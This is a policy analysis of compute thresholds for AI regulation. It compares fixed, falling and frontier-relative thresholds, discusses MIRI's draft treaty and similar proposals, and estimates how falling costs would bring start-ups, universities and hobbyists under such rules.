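Supervising the hundredth model that can help an amateur with a dangerous task may prevent less harm than supervising the first. The first creates a new risk, but by the time there are a hundred, anyone who wants that help can probably find it, and society may have learned to defend itself. This argument is strongest when anyone can download one of the earlier models. It is weaker for risks that depend on the developer's own conduct, such as careless testing or poor security, because each additional developer adds to those risks.

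The later models are also not always more capable. A developer with good methods can stay below the threshold and still train a better model than a developer with poor methods who uses 10^25 FLOP. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, Qwen-2.5 72B performed like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice what Alibaba had used.

If the threshold is meant to identify only the most advanced models, the rising count is a fault. With 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, about nine in ten would fall outside the leading 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to focus on. The leading group also changes quickly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of language model capabilities for roughly a year after its release in 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. A regulator that worked through models in the order they arrived could easily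 spend most of its time on models that competitors had already overtaken.

A regulator could leave the threshold where it is and still treat the models above it differently. It could test the strongest models thoroughly and ask the developers of the rest for little more than a notification, which would take some staff time but let it keep track of them. The AI Act makes this difficult because all providers of models with systemic risk have the same basic duties unless they get an exemption. With 165 models, reviewing exemption requests could become a large part of the unit's work.

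## Proposals to lower the threshold as efficiency improves

A fixed threshold covers more developers every year, but it also lets developers build more capable models without crossing it. If the compute needed for a certain ability falls by a factor of g each year, a regulator that wants to inspect or stop every model with that ability has to lower the threshold by the same factor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this steady fall the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules.

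*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, forecast that the cost of training a model with the capabilities of a 10^26 FLOP run would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. That forecast combines better algorithms with cheaper chips. If chips improve at the 1.49-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimates, it implies a g of only about 2.3, lower than most recent estimates. Even at that rate, better algorithms alone would let developers build the same model with about a thirtieth of the compute by 2028 and avoid the approval process.

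Most people who want a falling threshold want it as part of a ban. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a government might need to act before a dangerous model exists, because training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few. Nobody knows how to prove to another country that a developer has deleted every copy. A government that discovered the danger only after the model was trained would therefore have to police small clusters as well as large data centres. Barnett argues that the threshold has to come down if better algorithms make it possible to train such a model below it.

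### Early proposals for a falling limit

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 TIME article by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Yudkowsky considered the six-month pause that an open letter had just asked of AI companies far too short. He wrote that governments should set a limit on the compute anyone may use to train a model and "move it downward over the coming years" as algorithms improve. He wanted no exceptions for governments or armies, and said countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. He did not suggest a number for the limit, a rate at which to lower it or an institution to make the decision.

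Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed banning AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and requiring safeguards, such as outside audits, for those between 10^21 and 10^24. To account for dangerous AI needing less compute over time, countries would meet at least once a year to review the limit. They would also negotiate the creation of an agency that could adjust both thresholds, or lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that developers could build advanced AI safely. The ban would cover possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which companies and the public were already using.

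In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) also chose 10^24 FLOP, but they would let only a single international consortium develop models above it. The consortium would also set and update this limit on everyone else's work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a similar plan by Bilge, in which a joint laboratory would have exclusive rights above 10^23 FLOP.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much higher limit in Keep the Future Human. He would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and running a model at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about half the compute that the training limit would allow. The United States would first ask companies to stay below the limit and require them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make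 advanced chips. An international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something close to a mathematical proof of safety.

Aguirre's method of counting compute also addresses two of the gaps in European law. A distilled model's total includes the compute used to train its teacher, and the speed limit restricts how much computation a model can use to produce its answers. But a limit of 10^27 FLOP leaves much room for algorithmic progress. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today will take 10^24 FLOP in a little over six years.

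Regulators could also use a falling threshold for reporting. One suggestion for President Biden's executive order was to keep the threshold at 10^26 FLOP for developers using standard methods and lower it for those with more efficient ones. A developer whose methods were four times as efficient would have to report a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, since the result would match a standard run of 10^26 FLOP. This amounts to a threshold in effective compute, which Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use. Researchers do not agree on which performance test should define it, developers could deliberately do badly on that test, and nobody can measure the result before training. Developers would also have to reveal how efficient their methods are, which they usually keep secret.

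### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI published a much more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at all intellectual tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

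Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and lets developers carry out runs below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a country must give the coalition's technical body all the code and training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve the run in writing. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

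People could keep using existing models, but the agreement would limit further training to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the parameters of many of these models, so governments could not realistically stop people from running them. Governments could still prevent large improvements, because those take a lot of compute.

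In a separate explanation of the thresholds, MIRI writes that it would prefer to limit what models can do, but that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. It chose 10^24 FLOP, which it acknowledges is a gamble, because that is a little less than developers used for some models close to the frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. MIRI did not consider even the best models of 2025 dangerous enough to ban, but it wanted a margin because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and because training methods would improve during the year or two before an agreement could take effect. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a run at the limit two years later would be equivalent to a 2025 run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice what R1 used.

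The lower threshold is meant to exempt hobbyists. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP at full speed. Owners of larger clusters would have to put them in monitored facilities. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips would need two years at full speed to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, or four to seven years at the 30 to 50% utilisation typical of large runs.

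The agreement has no schedule for lowering these thresholds. The director-general, who heads the technical body, proposes changes, and the United States and China can each veto them as the first members of the Executive Council. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The technical body can test models trained below the limit to learn what developers can now achieve with a given amount of compute. The Council also holds a conference every three years to review the whole agreement, but it can change a threshold between conferences.

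The veto protects the agreement from being weakened, since a country that wants a higher threshold needs its rival's consent. It also makes a permanent cut difficult. If a new training method gave one country's companies an advantage, that country could let an emergency cut expire after 30 days.

### Restricting research to keep the threshold stable

Even with a lower training threshold, the coalition would still have to find the computers. If g is 3, after three years a cluster of 16 H100s could train a model that once required 432. To keep the same level of assurance, the coalition would then have to monitor anyone with more than 0.6 of an H100, and after five years anyone with more than 0.07. MIRI's *Summary* estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so by then the limit would cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments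 could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

Article VIII tries to slow the efficiency gains themselves. It restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or greatly reduce the compute needed to train them. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run over many small clusters. The technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

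If these restrictions reduced g to 1, the thresholds could stay where they are. Even a smaller reduction would make a large difference. Over five years, the compute needed for a given capability falls 243-fold if g is 3, but only 2.5-fold if g is 1.2.

Research restrictions would also reduce the risk of a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given performance 7.2-fold, about two years of ordinary progress in one step. A regulator who expected gradual improvement would have had little warning. Some future approach to AI might not need large amounts of compute, in which case no training compute threshold would work.

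To check that countries obey, inspectors would allow only approved methods in training runs above 10^22 FLOP. A secret laboratory could still invent a better algorithm, but it would risk discovery by using it in a monitored data centre. Governments would also interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. That makes large secret projects hard to staff unnoticed, but a few people with an unconventional idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

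Governments have restricted research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is produced, even by a private company. The United States also used arms-export rules to limit the spread of encryption methods until 1996. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it here because better algorithms would still make AI more capable if only compute were limited.

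A limit on compute might slow algorithmic progress even without separate restrictions on research. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress came from using methods at larger scales. If so, preventing larger training runs would also prevent some of the gains.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. Half could have been developed under a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or under a limit of eight H100s. That suggests a limit on compute would not stop researchers from finding better methods. But the result counts improvements without measuring how much compute they saved, and some of the 18 may be most useful in runs that the agreement would ban. The two findings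 are compatible, because researchers might keep producing ideas while getting less benefit from them.

In his later paper, Barnett expects that governments would need some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months. He warns that controls on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. He classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A government can lower a threshold that turns out to be too high, but researchers will still know the methods already published. A government that is serious about a long ban therefore has a reason to restrict research early. Restrictions this severe would be hard to justify for a reporting duty, since the government could accept reports from more developers or tolerate some gaps.

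### Three ways to lower a threshold

None of these proposals sets in advance how fast the threshold would fall. Most let an agency or a conference decide when to lower it, and MIRI's agreement adds tests that could reveal gains in efficiency. A law could also lower the threshold by formula.

| | Formula fixed in advance | Periodic decision | Cut after a measured advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A forecast of g | Recent estimates of g, test results, evidence about harm and defences | Test results and verified compute for models below the threshold |
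| Who decides | The legislature, once | A regulator or treaty body | A technical body applying agreed criteria |
| Notice to developers | Years | Usually weeks or months | Little or none |

A formula could be as simple as dividing the threshold by three every January. Its main advantage is that the threshold falls even if the regulator is as inactive as the European Commission and the US Commerce Department have been. Developers can also plan years ahead.

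The disadvantage is that the legislature has to forecast g, and any error compounds each year. The formula also can't adjust for an invention as important as the Transformer. It has no stopping point, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP that is cut threefold each year reaches 10^22 in a little over six years. A legislature could prevent this with a minimum level or an expiry date. If the threshold is for a ban, a published schedule also gives developers a reason to rush, because a company that knows its planned run will be illegal in January can start it in the autumn.

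A regulator who decides periodically can consider all of this, as well as evidence unrelated to efficiency. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends reviewing compute rules at least once a year, because they can become too strict as well as too loose. If g is 3, a threshold that was right at one annual review is three times too high by the next. With a review every two months, which is closer to what Heim and Koessler suggest, it would be about 20% too high. In practice, the regulator is more likely to fail by not acting. Companies will lobby against a cut, small developers will object to new duties, and in a treaty a single powerful country may be able to block the decision.

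A regulator can avoid forecasting efficiency gains by lowering the threshold only after measuring them. Suppose it chooses a reference model that took 10^25 FLOP to train. When another developer matches that model on agreed tests using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the regulator halves the threshold. To learn of such models, the regulator needs a second, lower threshold for reporting. The monitoring MIRI proposes between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would provide that information.

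A threshold that is lowered in response to measured efficiency gains will lag behind them. With a reporting rule, the regulator misses one model and catches the next, but with a ban, the model that prompts the cut may be the one the ban was supposed to prevent. Measurements can also mislead. A rule that responded to the single comparison between GPT-5 and Grok 4 would have cut the threshold fivefold in a month. Waiting for several examples would avoid this mistake but delay the cut. Developers who expect a cut would also have a reason to hide an efficient method or deliberately score badly on the tests.

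A legislature could combine the approaches by lowering the threshold every year by default and requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for choosing a different number. The threshold would then fall even if the regulator did nothing, whereas under Article 51(3) it would stay the same. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should be able to change even an automatic threshold, since a formula cannot reflect what regulators later learn about risk. An emergency power like the director-general's could deal with sudden advances.

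### Whether the threshold should fall as fast as g

Heim and Koessler treat g as an upper limit on how fast to lower the threshold, because the same capability may become less dangerous over time. AI may help defenders as much as attackers, for example by finding software flaws that companies can fix. The number of people who want to cause harm may also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If a regulator chose a low threshold only because it did not know which models were dangerous, it should expect to raise the threshold as it learns more.

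A regulator can include these developments in the calculation. Suppose that better defences double the effective compute an attacker's model needs each year. If g is 3, the threshold has to fall only 1.5-fold a year to keep risk constant. Over five years that is a 7.6-fold cut, compared with 243-fold if the regulator considers only efficiency. If defences improved faster than algorithms, the threshold could rise. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast defences improve, and the rate is probably very different for computer security and for biological weapons.

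Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will keep up. Some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have better tools for a time before anyone secures the most important systems. They also expect superintelligence to create kinds of technology that nobody has prepared for.

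MIRI replies more generally that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability requires. It compares governments to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is, and says the driver should brake. MIRI also notes that AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

The cliff analogy does not show how low the threshold should be. On its own, it would justify almost any cut, and MIRI accepts that a threshold set too low would give up a great deal of useful AI. There is also some evidence that the leading models of 2025 had not reached the cliff. Millions of people used them without the kind of catastrophe MIRI fears, and MIRI itself did not think they were dangerous enough to ban. A government could therefore set a threshold that keeps new models at about that level rather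 than below it.

But the uncertainty supports lowering the threshold once a government has chosen it. If the threshold stays fixed, better algorithms take developers past the level of capability that people have experience with, without anyone having to decide that this is safe. Lowering the threshold at rate g prevents that. Anyone who wants a slower decline would then have to show that defences have improved. That demand is reasonable if a mistake could be irreversible, but less so for a reporting duty, where mistakes are easier to correct.

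## Whom a falling threshold captures

A threshold that falls as fast as training becomes more efficient stays at the same level of capability, but more developers can reach that level each year. At first only a few large companies can. If the threshold keeps falling, it also captures university groups and eventually hobbyists, who then face duties or a ban that lawmakers wrote with large companies in mind.

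### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this process with a simple model. A developer who invests i dollars gets f_h(i) operations, where f_h is hardware price-performance. Training with those operations produces a model whose performance, p, depends on algorithmic efficiency, f_a:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

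Both functions improve over time, so reaching a given level of performance takes less investment each year. More developers can therefore reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Every developer also gets a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

They follow three kinds of developer, each with a fixed budget. The large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. The secondary firm, perhaps a start-up or a company that adds AI tools to its products, can afford sizeable training runs but does not try to lead. The individual has little money for computing, and this category also includes academics and small collaborative projects. At first, none of them can train a model with a new ability, "Capability X". The large investor can do so after one round of efficiency gains, the secondary firm after a second, and the individual after a third,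 by which time the large investor's models are well past that level.

Training costs have fallen like this before. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the result for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. The cost of training the image classifier in Winter and Bullock's example fell about 3.8-fold a year.

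A threshold that falls as algorithms become more efficient captures the large investor, the secondary firm and the individual in the order they gain Capability X, which is what its supporters want.

The performance effect is a reason to concentrate on large investors instead. Frontier companies usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and Pilz and colleagues expect their lead to last. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest developers. These companies also share less of what they learn. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. If the worst risks come from the most capable models, a regulator can address them by supervising a few companies, "at least for a time". It can use that time to prepare for others catching up, for example by requiring firms that synthesise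 DNA to screen their orders.

This works less well for abilities with a ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a company that spends a thousand times more gains almost nothing. If a dangerous ability has a similar ceiling, an individual can eventually do as much with it as anyone else, and the leading companies cannot rely on better models for defence, although they can still run more copies. Some abilities may also favour attackers. A very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one. The case for lowering a threshold to keep covering a capability, even once individuals can reach it, is strongest for abilities like these.

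### The cost of the cheapest captured run

The price of computing shows how quickly a falling threshold would reach that point. An Nvidia H100 chip performs up to about 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. At 40% utilisation, that gives 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. The chip rented for $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so a dollar buys about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP.

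Suppose a regulator starts with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and divides it by three every year, while a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year. The cost of the smallest run that reaches the threshold falls by a factor of 3.9 each year, close to the historical rates for GPT-3 and the image classifier.

| Years from start | Falling threshold (FLOP) | Cheapest run at the falling threshold | Cheapest run at a fixed 10^25 |
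|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | $21 million | $21 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $1.4 million | $12 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | $23,000 | $5.6 million |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10^21 | $390 | $2.5 million |

After eight years, a training run at the fixed threshold would still cost as much as a house in an expensive city, while one at the falling threshold would cost less than many phones.

The starting figure is about three times Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, and it depends on volatile H100 rental prices. Digital Citizen (2026) reports that an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January. At that price, every cost in the table would be about a third lower. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Newer chips would not necessarily make the run cheaper, because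 H100s can still offer the best price-performance for training, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

The rise in rents also means that a rented dollar bought less compute over 2026, rather than the assumed 1.3 times as much. The rise may not last, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the autumn. Over several years, 1.3 is a fairly cautious assumption, below the 1.49 that Epoch AI estimates from chips' purchase prices. The cheapest captured run in year five would cost $85,000 if rents never fell, and $12,000 if a dollar bought 1.49 times as much compute each year.

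The choice of g matters much more. The cheapest captured run in year five costs about $295,000 if the regulator lowers the threshold by a factor of 1.8 a year, and $1,300 if the factor is 5.3. At January's rents, these costs would be about $200,000 and $900. The two factors are the ends of the range that Epoch AI reported in 2025.

### From leading laboratories to hobbyists

When reaching the threshold costs $21 million, the developers who can afford it are mainly the leading laboratories, other large technology companies and a few well-funded start-ups. After two years, when the cost has fallen to $1.4 million, many ordinary start-ups can also afford it, as can banks or carmakers that want their own model.

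A falling threshold would probably capture universities later. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, a level that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more to reach at the time. Companies alone had developed 71 of them, universities alone only two, and companies and universities together another six. In the worked example, a run at the threshold costs about $350,000 after three years, which is in that range, and $23,000 by year five, which would fit into many research grants. A run of that size could train a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which a university group might do to test an idea about training data.

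In year eight, $390 is within a hobbyist's budget. The threshold of 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP is enough compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens.

These figures cover only the cost of renting chips for one successful run. A developer also has to pay for staff, data and failed attempts, and needs to know how to train a model, so fewer people will cross the threshold than can afford the chips. The falling threshold is also based on the assumption that better algorithms help everyone equally. The leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements do little for small runs. If the regulator measures g from the leading companies' models, it will probably lower the threshold faster than students can catch up. Many of the students captured will then have weaker models than those the regulator originally meant to cover.

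The threshold eventually falls so low that a developer could cross it without renting anything. If an H100 matches three to ten consumer graphics cards, as MIRI estimates, one card at 40% utilisation could perform 1.2 × 10^21 to 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. The table shows when a year-long run would cross the threshold on a card sold today and on one bought later, assuming the same money buys a card 1.3 times as fast each year.

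| Yearly cut in the threshold | Card sold today | Card bought later |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 13 to 15 years | 9 to 11 years |
| 3-fold | 7 to 8 years | 6 to 7 years |
| 5.3-fold | About 5 years | 4 to 5 years |

A person who spent a year training a model on a gaming computer would then be a regulated AI developer. Few people would do this when they could rent faster chips for a few hundred dollars, but a threshold falling threefold a year still comes within reach of home computers in well under a decade.

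### Counting the models below the frontier

Only a handful of models are above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists 33 above 10^25. In May 2025, it knew of at least 324 models that were likely above 10^23 and considered 156 of them notable. A threshold that starts at 10^25 and falls threefold a year reaches 10^23 in a little over four years. If EU negotiators had adopted such a schedule in December 2023, the threshold would now be about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP and reach 10^23 early in 2028.

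Epoch AI does not appear to have published a newer total, but its earlier ones allow a rough estimate of growth. Rahman and colleagues found their 81 models in the spring of 2024, and Epoch AI later announced a dataset with more than 180. An increase from 81 to 324 in 14 months would be about 3.3-fold growth a year. This probably overstates the trend, because the 81 were only the models with confirmed training details. Another 86 might have been above 10^23, and if all of them were, growth was closer to 1.8-fold a year. At these two rates, there would be roughly 750 to 1,900 models by December 2026. The range is crude, but even its lower end is more than twenty times the number of models on the 10^25 list.

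A lower threshold also involves more governments. The developers on the 10^25 list came from four countries, while the developers of the 81 models above 10^23 came from 18. This hardly matters for a national law, but a treaty that bans training would need most of those countries to join, or some way to stop their developers from getting chips.

Counts of models become less reliable at lower thresholds, because researchers search in places where large models tend to appear. Rahman and colleagues checked the top models on popular benchmarks and searched Hugging Face for models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. They also searched the news in 15 languages besides English. A model trained with 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP may have fewer than a billion parameters, rank below the top models on every benchmark and get no news coverage. Companies also build models into security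 software or customer service tools without publishing any details.

Epoch AI's categories add to the problem. Its *Data on AI Models* defines a large-scale model as one above 10^23 FLOP, so its systematic search stops there. Below that level it mainly records notable models, and even above it, fewer than half of the 324 models were notable. Rahman and colleagues thought hundreds of models were above 10^22 FLOP by 2024. Nobody seems to have a useful estimate of how many are above 10^21.

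A regulator would learn more by estimating how many people could cross the threshold than by counting existing models. When a training run at the threshold costs $21 million, the two numbers are similar, because a company that can afford one has probably already tried. When it costs $390, millions of people could cross the threshold, and how many do so in a given year may depend on whether someone has published an easy guide.

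### How low a regulator can enforce a threshold

MIRI concedes that even a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest its draft agreement would allow outside monitored facilities, "probably isn't reliably monitorable". It adds that inspectors would notice 100,000 chips on a 10^26 FLOP run much more easily than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 FLOP run. This is a reason for higher thresholds, but MIRI chose to give it little weight.

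At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. A threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls threefold a year drops below that after about three and a half years. From then on, someone could cross it in less than a year with a cluster this size, which inspectors probably cannot find. After five years the same cluster would need 11 weeks, and after eight years less than three days. Faster chips would shorten these times further.

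Cloud companies could help for a while by checking their customers' identities and watching for suspicious activity, as Pilz and colleagues suggest. A customer who spends $23,000 renting H100s over a few weeks might attract attention, but one who spends $390 would look like thousands of others.

A commenter on MIRI's explanation thinks superintelligence might take only 10^20 FLOP to build. That is 27 hours on one H100, which would cost about $80 at current rental prices. The commenter argues that governments could not realistically police runs that small, so nobody should adopt a plan that requires them to.

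The argument applies to any threshold that falls without a stopping point, though few people would put the figure so low. Below some level, lowering the threshold brings more people under the law without giving the regulator any more control over them. A legislator could stop the threshold there and rely on other measures, such as MIRI's restrictions on research or the screening of DNA orders, for smaller runs.

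Some dangerous models may be below that level anyway. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and that similar tools might help someone develop a biological weapon. A threshold starting at 10^25 FLOP and falling threefold a year would take more than ten years to reach AlphaFold, and it would cover many harmless language models first. For such specialised models, a separate threshold or a different kind of rule makes more sense than waiting for the general threshold to fall far enough.

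### Lowering or raising the threshold

Algorithmic progress can be an argument for either lowering or raising the threshold, a choice Heim and Koessler describe as a dilemma. Lowering the threshold at the pace of that progress keeps it at the same level of capability but extends the burden to start-ups and academics. Raising it keeps the burden off them but leaves more capable models below the threshold.

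The seriousness of the dilemma depends on what a developer above the threshold must do. Suppose that a short notification takes two hours of work, worth $100, and that testing a model and assessing its risks costs $100,000. Real costs vary widely, but these figures are enough to show the pattern. The table compares them with the cost of the cheapest captured run.

| Years from start | Cheapest captured run | Notification, as a share of the run's cost | Testing, as a share of the run's cost |
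|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $21 million | Almost nothing | 0.5% |
| 2 | $1.4 million | Less than 0.01% | 7% |
| 5 | $23,000 | 0.4% | More than 4 times the cost |
| 8 | $390 | 26% | About 260 times the cost |

Notification stays tolerable for a long time. In year five it costs a university group 0.4% of its computing budget, less than a small change in chip prices would. The regulator would probably have trouble first. If each notice takes half an hour to read, 1,000 a year would occupy one person for about a third of their time, and 100,000 would occupy about 30 people, almost as many as work in the Commission's whole unit for advanced models. An online form and automatic sorting would reduce the work.

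By year eight, a notification duty is hard to defend even though it costs only $100. Most hobbyists will not have heard of it. The regulator will look absurd if it fines them for failing to notify, but people will learn to ignore the rule if it never does. Someone who plans to misuse a model is also unlikely to report it, so the regulator would hear mainly from people it had no reason to worry about.

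Testing becomes a problem much earlier. A start-up might treat it as an ordinary business expense in year two, but by year four the tests cost more than the cheapest captured run, which costs about $90,000. Developers would probably respond by staying just under the threshold or using a model someone else had trained. Heim and Koessler would accept safeguards based on compute alone if the threshold were high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies. A falling threshold meets that condition only at first, so a legislature that starts with heavy duties would have to lighten them as the threshold falls or exempt small developers.

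A ban is easy for a developer to obey, but by year five it would stop much of the academic research on how language models work. Universities also do some of the AI safety research, which supporters of a ban want continued.

The best argument for accepting this loss is that the danger does not depend on who trains the model. If Capability X could kill millions of people, a student who has it is at least as worrying as a company that does, because the company has a security team and a reputation to protect. On this view, the burden should spread to smaller developers as they become able to build dangerous models, and a legislature that exempted them would leave out the developers it most needs to cover.

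That argument holds only if the threshold closely follows the dangerous capability, and a regulator who misestimates g may be off by a factor of ten or more within five years. It also depends on people obeying the ban. In year five, a law-abiding university group would cancel its project, while someone with 16 chips in a basement could go ahead. The ban would prevent most of the research but only some of the misuse.

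Individuals can also get a capability without training a model. They can pay to use a company's model, in which case the company can refuse dangerous requests, or they can download a model whose parameters a developer has published. In the spring of 2024, 38 of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues counted were available for download. Once a model with Capability X can be downloaded, banning hobbyists from training their own achieves very little.

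A ban that starts before anyone has trained such a model avoids this problem, since there is nothing to download. Extending the ban to ever smaller developers then has a clear purpose, because the first of them to cross the threshold could release the model to everyone else. Governments therefore have a reason to lower the threshold as far as universities and homes, for as long as they can still find the computers, if large companies have never been allowed to train a model with the capability, but not if those companies have already trained and published one. Pilz and colleagues expect a pause in development to work only while few developers could break it. A longer pause would need worldwide coordination and strict control of computing, and they doubt that even this would fully stop the capability from spreading.

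## Thresholds tied to the frontier, to cost or to the developer's size

A legislature that wants to leave universities and hobbyists alone can set the threshold at a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run, exempt runs below a certain cost, or regulate only developers with a large revenue or research budget. These designs keep the number of regulated developers fairly small, but the models they exempt become more capable every year.

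### A fraction of the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold follows a simple formula:

threshold = k × largest training run to date

The legislature sets the threshold as a fraction, k, of the most compute used to train any model so far. If k is one tenth, the rule applies to any model trained with at least a tenth of that amount.

The largest known training run is now probably the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations, about fifty million times as many as OpenAI used for its first GPT model in 2018. That is roughly 9 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would be 9 × 10^25. Before Astra, the largest known run was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold would have been 5 × 10^25. A company planning a run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP would have been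 above the earlier threshold but below the new one, and so would have lost its duties because a competitor trained a larger model.

Kumar and Manning describe a version that gives developers some notice. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator sets a threshold based on the largest existing model, and that threshold applies to every model trained in the period. Developers often plan large training runs more than three months ahead, so they would still have to guess what their competitors will do.

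The table compares median forecasts of how many new models each rule would cover in a year. The figures for fixed thresholds are approximate because they are differences between cumulative totals from Kumar and Manning.

| New models per year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| At least 1/3 of the largest run | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
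| At least 1/10 of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| At least 1/30 of the largest run | 20 | 22 | 24 | 23 |

A regulator with a one-tenth threshold could plan for about 15 new models a year, while one with a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to plan for three times as many by 2028. The forecast is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 7 to 35 models for the one-tenth threshold in 2028.

The steady count follows largely from Kumar and Manning's assumption that models within a factor of ten of the largest keep using about 90% of each year's training compute. If the largest model uses 15% of the total and the others average 40% of its compute, that 90% is enough for 13 or 14 models. The number would change if developers shared the compute more or less evenly, but not if they all doubled their compute. The actual count was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023. The forecast for 2024 is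 31, because the year's largest model used only about a tenth of all training compute and many others came close to it in size.

The rule also follows the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the most capable. *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post (backslashN, 2026), reports Anthropic's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including later training, and that many used considerably less. A reply points out that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released this year, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Even so, a threshold of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would probably miss several models that were among the best when they came out.

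### Reasons to raise a threshold

Heim and Koessler would consider raising a threshold if regulators learned that models of a certain size were harmless, if society adapted to what models can do, or if supervision became too costly for regulators and small developers. In the first two cases, a regulator can exempt more models without making anyone less safe, but not in the third.

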